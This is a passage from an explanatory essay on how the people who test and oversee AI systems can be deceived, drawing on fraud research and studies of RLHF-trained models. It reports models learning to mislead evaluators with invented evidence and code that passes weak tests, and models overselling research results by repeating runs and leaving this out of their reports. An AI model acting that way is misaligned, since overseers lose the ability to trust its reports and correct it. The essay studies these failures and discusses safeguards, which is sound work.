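| Expert, neutral threshold | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Expert who thinks she is hard to fool | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Novice, neutral threshold | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |

The belief nearly doubles the share of frauds that the expert misses, from 16% to 31%. She now falls for as many frauds as the novice does, although she is still much better at telling frauds from genuine messages. With a smaller change in threshold, she would be deceived more often than one would expect from her skill, but less often than the novice.

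These numbers are invented, and no one has yet measured how much such a belief changes an expert's threshold. To find out, researchers would need to test people's skill at recognizing deception and ask how easily they think they could be fooled. They would then need to send them simulated frauds over several months and track how they treat genuine messages. If the argument is right, among people with equal skill, those who think they are hardest to fool should fall for the most frauds. Telling a randomly chosen subset about their own past mistakes would help show whether the belief was responsible.

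## When the people who test and oversee AI systems are the targets

Red-teamers try to make AI systems misbehave in order to find their faults, and overseers decide whether to approve, correct or stop a system's work. Both get plenty of practice at noticing when a system's output misleads someone. Whether that practice protects them depends partly on whether the output is misleading someone else or them, since the same person can be in either position at different times.

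### Three positions

Suppose Priya works for a company whose customers talk to a chatbot. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce language from large amounts of text. On Monday she reads records of its conversations and finds that it falsely told a customer his warranty had run out. She is an onlooker because the chatbot misled the customer, not her.

On Tuesday she talks to the chatbot herself. As a participant, she has to think of questions while following the answers. On Wednesday she reads the chatbot's report on its own performance and decides whether the chatbot can keep handling claims. She is the target of deception if the report misleads her into approving it.

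She can take part in a conversation without being a target. If she plays a customer on Tuesday and the chatbot gives her the same false date, she isn't deceived, because she has the warranty in front of her. But she may be the target even when she only reads the records, like the F.B.I. agents listening to Mickey's telephone call. For example, a chatbot might end each conversation with a note in the log that the customer went away satisfied. The customer never sees that note, so if it is false, the target is whoever reads the log.

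### How ratings shape the output

Developers often train language models on human ratings, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers, and a second program learns to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell good answers from bad ones, this training rewards whatever makes a bad answer look good.

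Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are hesitant, and the other half are confident and include made-up figures. Raters approve 30% of the hesitant answers and 60% of the confident ones. In a simplified version of the training, the model learns in each round only from the answers that raters approved. Because raters approve confident answers twice as often, the ratio of confident to hesitant answers doubles every round, rising from 1:1 to 8:1 after three rounds. At that point, 89% of the wrong answers are confident, and raters approve 57% of all wrong answers, up from 45%.

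The made-up figures became common because they led raters to approve wrong answers, so their function is to mislead, like that of the crayfish's claws. On the functional definition, this is deception aimed at the rater, even though the process doesn't require the model to intend anything or know that raters exist.

### Training that misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends to make a model misleading. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

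The researchers first trained the models to imitate good examples, then trained them further to win approval. For the questions, approval came either from people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question or from a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded any that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

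Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions judged the answers, and ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training for approval.

| Task and source of approval | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
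|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The training barely changed how many outputs were correct. If we treat that number as constant, the table also shows whether evaluators had become readier to approve everything or worse at telling right from wrong. Let W be the share of all outputs that were wrong and approved, and R the share that were right and approved. Approval is R + W, so it rises by the change in R plus the change in W. Mistakes rise with W and fall with R. Therefore:

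change in W = ½ (change in approval + change in mistakes)

For the programs this gives ½ (14.3 + 14.4), about 14.4 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For the questions, W rose by 10.8 points and R fell by 4.8 with the first source of approval. With the second, W rose by 8.4 points and R by only 1.0. If the evaluators had only become less guarded, they would have approved more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so they had also become worse at telling the two apart.

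In experiments with human liars, by contrast, targets differed from onlookers mainly in their threshold. Here, the evaluators did worse because the errors had become harder to see. Wrong arguments, which had often contradicted themselves before the training, became consistent and were backed by more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote. An onlooker given the same outputs would probably have missed the same errors, so being a target mattered because it determined what the evaluators had to judge.

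Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes on outputs from after the training, depending on the task and the source of approval, so the decline wasn't due to a few gullible people. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on these outputs. But the passages were far too long to read properly in three minutes, and someone with a whole afternoon might have caught many of the errors. The models were also small, and newer systems have long overtaken them. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the outputs were actually correct, the wrong outputs misled people much less often, which supports their view that the flawed reward caused the problem.

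Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the people best at finding errors in ordinary work are also the hardest to mislead with output from a model trained to win approval.

### Reports that oversell

Newer models have also given misleading accounts of their work on a much harder task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a method people had recently published, which neither model had seen.

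Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable's method achieved no improvement. Both models reported inflated results, which they got by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by luck from run to run, so the best of many runs makes a method look better than it is. For example, if luck gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

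The models' working records show that both recognised the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described in detail methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing research behind those methods.

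The reports misled by leaving things out, as Mary did when John asked about Valentino. According to Owen and Bye, they weren't directly untrue, so checking each sentence for accuracy would have missed the problem. The researchers leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent, and the evaluation can't show whether training on ratings caused the behaviour.

The researchers detected the deception in the reports aimed at them by reading the working records, which were not aimed at them. They could lose this advantage if developers began rewarding models for records that look honest. Training would then shape the records for a reader, as it shaped the answers in Wen's experiment. This is an inference from how the training works, and the evaluation didn't test it.

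This case doesn't show that overseers are good at catching misleading reports. We know about these reports because the researchers checked them, and a report that had fooled everyone wouldn't appear in the article. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two more failures. AI agents spent six days on each of two research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors firmly rejected both results. These authors had the unusual advantage of having already worked on the same questions. Most overseers will have less information about a problem than a system that has just spent days on it.

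### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Talking with a model can also change what an assessor believes about the model itself. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer on Google's Responsible AI team, had the job of testing the company's chatbot, LaMDA, for prejudice, and asked it about subjects such as religion. According to Michigan Public (2022), Lemoine, who is also a Christian mystic priest, became intrigued and kept talking to it out of personal interest.

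He came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings or experiences of its own. His internal report was more careful than the headlines. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy* quotes it as calling sentience "a question to take seriously", but one that he could not yet answer definitively. When Google executives dismissed the report, he published his conversations with LaMDA. Google, which denied that LaMDA was sentient, suspended and later fired him.

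Lemoine didn't think that every program that claims to have feelings has them. The host of a 2023 Mind Matters interview told him that another model, GPT-3, had said it was sentient and then that it wasn't. Lemoine replied that GPT-3 only produces the most probable continuation of a text, while in LaMDA a language model was one component among many. This is a reason to treat the two systems differently, though having more components doesn't in itself make a system more likely to feel anything.

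The published conversations are weak evidence for Lemoine's conclusion. In a passage quoted by the Oxford Uehiro Centre, he tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether this is true. LaMDA answers "Absolutely" and adds that it is a person. Lemoine's question invites agreement. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to approve flawed answers that were assertive or told them what they wanted to hear. Training a model on such ratings could well teach it to agree.

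Lemoine was clearly a participant, but he may not have been a target, because it is uncertain whether LaMDA's answers served to convince anyone that it was sentient. Researchers also can't score his judgement as they would a verdict on an email, because there is no agreed test of sentience. His case does show that an expert tester with months of access can still disagree with other experts. But it is little evidence of how often testers come to believe that a system is sentient. According to The New York Times, as cited by Popular Science, hundreds of other Google researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and reached a different conclusion.

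### Does knowledge protect people from persuasive AI?

Controlled experiments give better evidence about what protects people who talk to a persuasive AI. Most measure persuasion in general, which can involve true arguments as well as deception.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems could use persuasion on the people who audit them. In their study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI systems and people argued for policies in typed conversations with members of the British public. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters'. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better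 than debaters who had since had extra coaching, so its advantage came largely from how much information it could supply.

The experts in this study were doing the persuading, so it doesn't show whether skilled persuaders are harder to persuade. It does hint that knowing more about an issue slightly reduces the AI's lead over human persuaders, which was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more.

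An experiment with false claims bears more directly on expertise. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

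In one version, with 420 students, the last discussion was about the correct answer each student had been most sure of, and the model argued for the wrong one. Among students who had talked with the model and never learned the correct answers, it persuaded 48% of those it had misled in all four earlier discussions and 38% of those it had helped. That difference could be chance, so misleading students four times in a row had no noticeable effect on the model's influence. When students learned the correct answer after each discussion, it persuaded 21% of those it had misled and 67% of those it had helped.

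People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject got more of its questions right on their own, but they were no better at resisting the adviser's arguments. This is a little like finding that the people who are best at detecting deception aimed at others are not the best at detecting deception aimed at themselves, though the study compared resisting the adviser with answering alone, not with watching someone else being misled. The result is also limited because few people rated their expertise as advanced, and because the researchers chose questions so that each person had got about half of them right, which removed the experts' usual advantage of knowing more of the answers. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were more resistant. For each standard deviation higher that people scored on this trait, the adviser persuaded them about four percentage points less often.

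People who notice that an adviser is unreliable may not work out why. In the first version, the adviser had instructions to argue for wrong answers, but students who had repeatedly seen it proved wrong were about as likely to think it was making honest mistakes as to think someone had told it to mislead them. An overseer who made the same error might correct a misleading report and keep trusting the system that wrote it.

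Knowing that the adviser was an AI didn't offer much protection either. In the last version of the experiment, Jones and colleagues didn't tell people whether their adviser was a person or a language model. People chose the answer their adviser had argued for in 83% of discussions with the model and 65% of those with a human, though some had agreed from the start. Yet afterwards 94% of those who had talked to the model correctly judged that it was an AI. On the last question, the model persuaded 69% of the people who recognised it as an AI and eight of the nine who took it for a person. Nine people are too few to rule out a real benefit from recognising the AI, and some people may have worked out what they were talking to only when the researchers asked.

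The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) fits this result. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the tasks about investments and food supplements, people believed they were trying out an AI service, but the model still changed many of their minds. The study had no comparison group that didn't know it was trying out an AI, so it can't show whether knowing helped people resist.

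Its results also suggest that someone who counts manipulative-looking messages in records could misjudge how far the targets were swayed. In conversations about public policy, the researchers either told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, or gave it only the goal of changing people's views. Its replies contained such tactics 30.3% of the time in the first case and 8.8% in the second, but the model was about equally effective in both.

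Familiarity with AI seems to help less than specific teaching about it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave about half of 274 people a tutorial in which they played a language model being trained, including on human ratings. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no reason or book a particular hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would be. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Prior experience of AI and expertise in it made no reliable difference.

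Warnings may help people resist persuasion even without a lesson. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some of 3,208 Americans saw a short notice before they talked politics with a language model. It explained that people can instruct such models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present information selectively. The notice reduced how much participants' opinions changed by about half. Also telling participants which way the model would argue had no detectable further effect.

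This is good evidence that a warning can reduce persuasion, but not that it makes people better judges. Every model in the experiment was trying to persuade, so people who had become more stubborn would have produced the same result. A test of judgment would also need models that gave balanced information, to see whether warned people still listened to them. It is also unclear how much a warning would help overseers, who already know everything in the notice. Knowing it may not be enough if they don't have it in mind while reading. In *Phishing for the Truth*, people were better at spotting fraudulent emails when they knew what the study was about.

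None of these experiments tested the same people on both an AI's deception of others and deception aimed at themselves. To find out whether the red-teamers who are best at detecting the first are also best at detecting the second, researchers could have a group of them search records for cases in which a model had misled someone. Later, the same red-teamers would approve or reject a long series of reports in their normal work, some of them misleading. Both the records and the reports would need to include many honest examples, so that red-teamers who were merely suspicious didn't appear skilled.

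### How AI differs from a human deceiver

Much of what we can say about assessors is still inferred from research on human liars, and some of it may not transfer to AI systems. An overseer has no friendship with a program to protect and can reject its report without embarrassment, so the extra trust that targets tend to show may be weaker in her case, though it may not disappear. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people found the language model more likeable than human advisers, and it was more likely to persuade them when its first message flattered them. The researchers haven't shown that the flattery caused the difference.

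An overseer may also have a high threshold because most of the work she sees is honest. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 reports are misleading and that she has a d′ of 2, which is far better than most people manage with lies. With a neutral threshold, she would flag about 8 of the misleading reports and 157 honest ones, which few employers would tolerate. If she raised her threshold enough to flag only 1% of honest reports, she would catch fewer than 4 of the 10 misleading ones. A red-teamer can be much more suspicious, because she expects to find faults and loses little by raising a false alarm. Someone with an excellent record as a red-teamer could therefore miss a lot as an overseer without having lost any skill. She might not expect this if the bias blind spot leads her to think that a persuasive report would sway her colleagues but not her.

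A program also doesn't get tired, while an overseer reading her sixtieth report of the day may be as tired as the jet-lagged Troy Hunt. And a system can make many attempts. If each misleading report has a 1% chance of getting past her, the chance that at least one of 200 does is 87%. Training on ratings raises the 1% chance by making the kinds of reports that get through more common.

Repetition can help the overseer too. She can put the same question to fresh copies of a model a hundred times, in different words, and compare the answers. A human suspect would remember what he had said before and try to keep his story straight.

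The records may help even more. Most targets of human lies have only their memory of the conversation, but an overseer can often read every message and every step the system took. Like the trained police interviewers, she has evidence to check the story against. If the system reports that a method worked the first time, she can look up how many times the system ran it. Owen and Bye's findings suggest that this can work, at least while the records are accurate. Checking also takes time, and a system that works for days can produce far more records than anyone will read.

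## Checks that do not depend on the target's own judgement

An overseer who compares a report with the system's records is relying on more than her impression of the report. Targets of fraud can do much the same by remembering a warning, asking somebody else, following a rule they set earlier or looking up a fact. A warning still depends heavily on their judgement, because they have to remember it and see that it applies.

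### Warnings in advance

Scheibe and colleagues tested warnings in 2014 on people who had already fallen for telemarketing fraud. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, volunteers telephoned some of them to warn about the scam they would later meet and others to warn about a different one, while a control group got no warning. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called to tell participants that they qualified for a federal grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply. The assistant asked only whether they would accept a package containing information and an invoice.

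Both warnings made people less likely to accept without reservation. The warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only at two weeks, not at four. The warning about a different scam still worked at four weeks, though it also led more people to voice doubts but take the package anyway. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), written by a committee that advises the American consumer regulator, suggests that people may remember the gist of a warning for longer than its details.

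The experiment is good evidence that a warning can change what targets do, since nobody had told them the call was a test. It doesn't show that they got better at telling frauds from honest offers, because the experiment included no honest offers.

Other warnings have been less effective. In a small study that the FTC review describes, Bullée and colleagues gave people a leaflet about technical support scams, but two weeks later the recipients were no better at avoiding a staged one. They also had an ID holder with another warning inside, yet over half complied with the scam, which required them to enter a number from the back of that ID. In Denmark, Jensen and colleagues found that a warning message to bank clients aged 40 and over did not change how many later became victims.

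*Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) cites a Japanese police survey in which 70.7% of scam victims had known the scammers' methods. Knowing the methods could still protect people. If 90% of the people who resisted had known them too, for example, knowing them would go with about 73% lower odds of becoming a victim. But 67.4% of the victims also said they hadn't thought of the possibility of a scam at the time, so many of them had knowledge they weren't using.

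Daiku and colleagues tested how this might happen. They gave 162 people descriptions of several psychological effects before an apparently unrelated task. For about half, the descriptions included an invented claim that white letters on a black background make readers gullible and that some con artists exploit this. Everyone then saw a white-on-black advertisement for bottled water for a minute. Some were told to read it carefully, while others had to do sums at the same time.

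Among the careful readers, those who had read the warning rated the advertiser as more manipulative than those who hadn't (5.01 against 4.20 on a seven-point scale). Among the distracted readers, the warning made no significant difference (4.47 against 4.35). Yet 76 of the 79 people warned later recognised the effect in a list, so nearly all of them had taken the warning in. The fear and urgency that fraudsters use to distract people may well have a similar result to the sums used here.

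A warning that appears during payment doesn't depend on memory, but people can still dismiss it. *Mental States* describes interviews with scam victims, about 53% of whom saw a warning from the payment platform while paying. About 35% of the victims skipped the warning. Others wondered why it had appeared and explained it away, and about 12% asked the scammer about it.

### A second person

The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* describes a dentist named Daniel who answered a call from a number listed as the local police. The caller said Daniel had missed jury duty and could avoid arrest by paying $400 in gift cards. Daniel really had forgotten to answer a jury summons, so the story made sense to him. He bought the cards, read out the codes and went back for another $400. This time a shop clerk took him aside and told him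 to hang up.

The clerk didn't have to be better than Daniel at detecting lies. Daniel was afraid of arrest and was listening to a convincing caller, while the clerk saw a customer buying hundreds of dollars in gift cards for somebody on the phone. A notice from the State of New Jersey (2022) on training shop staff lists similar signs, such as customers who buy several high-value cards or seem distressed.

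It is harder to say how often such interventions work. In the FINRA Foundation's survey of 1,408 people who had reported a scam, 20% of those who engaged with the scammer said that an organisation had stepped in or tried to. Of these, 51% avoided losing money. Across all respondents, 30% engaged without losing money and 23% engaged and lost some, so about 57% of everyone who engaged avoided a loss. People who had outside help did slightly worse than this average, probably because clerks and bank staff meet people who are about to pay, after the more doubtful ones have dropped out. A fair test would compare customers at the same stage, with and without a clerk who speaks up.

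People who engaged with a scammer and told nobody were more likely to lose money than those who told someone. Talking may have protected the others, or they may have talked because they already had doubts. Some victims in the Office of Fair Trading research avoided telling their families, so the people who most need a second opinion may be the least willing to ask for one. Scammers encourage this secrecy by telling their targets to speak to no one, and some coach them on how to answer a bank teller's questions.

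Even a well-informed outsider can fail to convince the target. Mr Lee, an 82-year-old retired engineer, sent more than $900,000 in ten weeks to scammers posing as a girlfriend who said she would inherit $15 million once they married. A bank president and an FBI agent told him it was a scam, but he believed neither. In Singapore, the police can place a temporary hold on a victim's account, which protects the money even if the victim still believes the scammer.

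### Groups judging lies

Daniel's clerk could see something that Daniel had overlooked. A second person who has only the same statement should help much less, since onlookers are barely better than chance at judging strangers' honesty from their speech and behaviour. Klein and Epley tested this in 2015 by asking individuals and groups of three to judge whether people on video were lying. In the first experiment, groups were right 61.7% of the time and individuals 53.6%, according to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*.

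This is more than voting could achieve. If three people are each right with probability p and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.536 this gives 55.4%, so the discussion itself must have added something. The study's abstract, which Bownds (2015) reprints, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the groups gained mainly by catching more lies, not through a weaker truth bias.

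Discussion did not make the groups reliable, though. Business Standard (2015) reports that in a later experiment, groups were right 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7%. The groups did about as well as individuals usually do.

Reading other people's opinions seems to help less than discussion. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues had 250 people judge 16 written accounts of holidays, half of them invented. Most participants then saw the verdicts and reasons of between one and 13 others before judging again, while a control group saw only a summary of the account. Accuracy across all participants rose from 64.6% to 66.6%, and larger groups did no better than small ones. Some of the gain may have come from judging the accounts a second time. Hamlin and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which pairs or small groups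 did no better than individuals, although one of those studies used only two speakers.

A group can also seem to improve by becoming more suspicious. In *Thinking together*, Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026) asked 111 students to rate two true and two false news stories before and after either discussing them in threes or writing down their own thoughts. On a six-point scale, accuracy on the false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion but did not change significantly after writing. Overall accuracy on the true stories fell from 3.30 to 3.15. That drop could be chance, but with only four stories it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from being better able to tell true stories from false ones.

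Everyone in these experiments was an onlooker. If a fraudster has won over a whole investment club, its members may only reassure one another. A second reader is more useful if she differs from the target, perhaps because she needs less evidence before objecting, knows something the target doesn't, or gains nothing if the story is true.

Suppose two readers each catch 60% of misleading messages, and either can stop a payment. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% of those messages will get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If the same messages fool both readers, 40% will get through, as with one reader. The second reader also adds false alarms. If each wrongly stops 10% of honest payments and those mistakes are unrelated, together they will stop 19%.

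### Rules fixed beforehand

Targets usually ask for advice or look something up only after they suspect something. In *In their own words*, a survey of fraud victims, 77.9% of the 393 who described their most serious fraud said they had noticed nothing to suggest a scam. Those who thought somebody could have prevented the fraud most often said that seeking information would have helped, but people seldom investigate an offer that seems fine.

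A rule set in advance does not depend on the target becoming suspicious, because it applies to every message of a certain kind. For example, someone might decide never to give bank details to a caller, and always to hang up and ring the number on her card. A fraudster can imitate the bank's manner and make its number appear on her screen, but when she rings the number on her card, she reaches the bank.

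Some evidence suggests that such plans help. In a 2003 AARP study described in the FTC review, people who made up their own plan for ending a telemarketing call were less responsive to a later test call. Telling people to imagine a masked robber at the door whenever they answered the phone did not help. In a field test by Kieffer and Mottola, people who had learned about scammers' tactics and the value of delaying a decision were much less likely to engage with a fraudulent offer. This doesn't show that delay works, because the lesson on tactics may have caused the difference.

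A rule protects people least when they can suspend it themselves. Fraudsters give their targets reasons to make an exception, as when Charlotte Cowles's callers told her that her savings would be safe as long as she spoke to no one. People who trust their own judgement may also see less need for a rule. In a survey of 2,000 adults cited in the FTC review, 83% thought other people were more likely to be scammed than they were. A bank's waiting period on all large transfers to new accounts applies however much the customer trusts her own judgement, though it also delays legitimate payments.

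Calling back lets the target rely on a fact instead of a judgement about how someone comes across. Hartwig's police trainees also relied on facts when they compared suspects' stories with evidence, and their accuracy rose to 85%. But few targets check facts of their own accord. In the FINRA Foundation survey, only 26% of those who engaged with a scam and avoided a loss had researched the offer, and 16% had looked into the scammer's background, whereas 71% said that something had felt wrong. A check also needs a source that the deceiver doesn't control, and it may miss a deception that uses only true statements.

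### The cost of suspecting everything

It may seem simpler to distrust everything. Suppose that 1% of an AI system's outputs are deceptive, and that a wary reader flags 80% of those and 30% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, she flags 80 of the 100 deceptive ones and 2,970 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of her flags that are right is:

80 / (80 + 2,970) = 2.6%

Most of her flags are wrong because honest outputs are so much more common than deceptive ones. This happens even though her d′ is about 1.4, nearly six times the average for people judging lies. Anyone who follows up her flags will find about 37 false alarms for every real case, and may soon stop taking them seriously.

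The table compares two ways of improving on this. In one, the same reader raises her threshold until she flags only 1% of honest outputs. In the other, she keeps her original threshold, but someone checks the facts behind every flag. This hypothetical check confirms 90% of the deceptive outputs she flagged and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest ones.

| Approach | Deceptive outputs flagged (of 100) | Honest outputs flagged (of 9,900) | Share of flags that are right |
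|---|---|---|---|
| Wary reader | 80 | 2,970 | 2.6% |
| Same reader, higher threshold | 17 | 99 | 15% |
| Wary reader, then a factual check | 72 | 30 | 71% |

Raising the threshold makes the flags more trustworthy but leaves 83 of the 100 deceptive outputs unflagged. The factual check keeps most of what the wary reader caught but requires 3,050 checks. Wariness can therefore be useful for deciding what to check, but it is a poor basis for a final verdict.

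### Using these checks on AI systems

Of the checks that could help people who assess AI systems, comparing claims with logs or tests has the most direct support. Owen and Bye found from working records that two models' reports had inflated their results. Tests need to be thorough, however, because in Wen and colleagues' study, many wrong programs passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

Researchers have also tried warnings with AI. Orchinik and Rand's short notice reduced political persuasion, though perhaps only by making people more stubborn.

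A company could also have someone who took no part in a conversation read the record of it. She wouldn't have to keep the conversation going, and the system couldn't adapt its answers to her doubts. Owen and Bye's work shows that reading records can expose a misleading report, but it didn't compare outside readers with people who had talked to the models. An outside reader can still be a target, and she may have motives of her own. For example, the Google executives who rejected Blake Lemoine's report on LaMDA had not spent months talking to it, but they had a product to protect.

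Another safeguard is to hide the model's favoured answer from assessors until they have reached their own. Wen and colleagues similarly did not tell evaluators whether an output came from before or after the training. This kept the evaluators' expectations from affecting the comparison, but the outputs still misled them. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students answered questions alone before talking to a language model, and many then gave up correct answers they had been sure of, so answering first is not enough. One proposal is for companies to record an assessor's first answer and have someone else investigate whenever she changes it, though this would sometimes delay a correct change of mind.

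Assessors who use benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring, normally write the criteria for approval before the exchange. Using such criteria to protect an assessor from a persuasive system is a proposal, similar to planning how to end a sales call before it starts. If a system fails a test and then explains why the failure doesn't matter, the explanation may be correct, but somebody who hasn't been talking to the system should decide. Fixed criteria still miss faults that nobody foresaw.

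Another proposal is to rotate assessors to limit how long any one person spends with a system, which might matter if long contact builds trust. The evidence from people is mixed, since friends in Burgoon and colleagues' experiment trusted the speaker more but judged the answers no less accurately. Rotation also brings in assessors who don't know the system's usual mistakes. Replacing one member of a pair at a time would preserve some of that knowledge.

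Companies could test these proposals by randomly assigning the same mixture of honest and misleading reports to different arrangements. They would need to count both the misleading reports each arrangement caught and the honest ones it rejected.

### How independent are outside evaluators?

People from outside a company may be freer to object than its own staff, whose colleagues want to release the product. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they inspect. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

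This arrangement gives the evaluators two of the advantages a second reader needs. They can look at evidence beyond what the company or its models present, and they can publish conclusions the company dislikes. Their position is weaker than a bank examiner's in one respect, because an examiner's authority comes from the law, while METR's access comes from Anthropic, which could presumably end it. Evaluators who want to keep their access might hesitate over a harsh finding, even if nobody asks them to soften it. Even short redactions could also matter, because readers can't judge the importance of what was removed.

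Evaluators who work inside a company may also grow close to its staff and become reluctant to accuse them. They would then need stronger evidence before criticising the staff, though they might be no worse at spotting problems. Rotating evaluators regularly would limit this, but new arrivals would have to learn how the company works.

Independent evaluators, such as METR's staff, can be targets of deception when they read a model's account of its own work, just as the company's employees can. To avoid relying on that account, they would need to run their own tests or examine records that the model didn't write for them.
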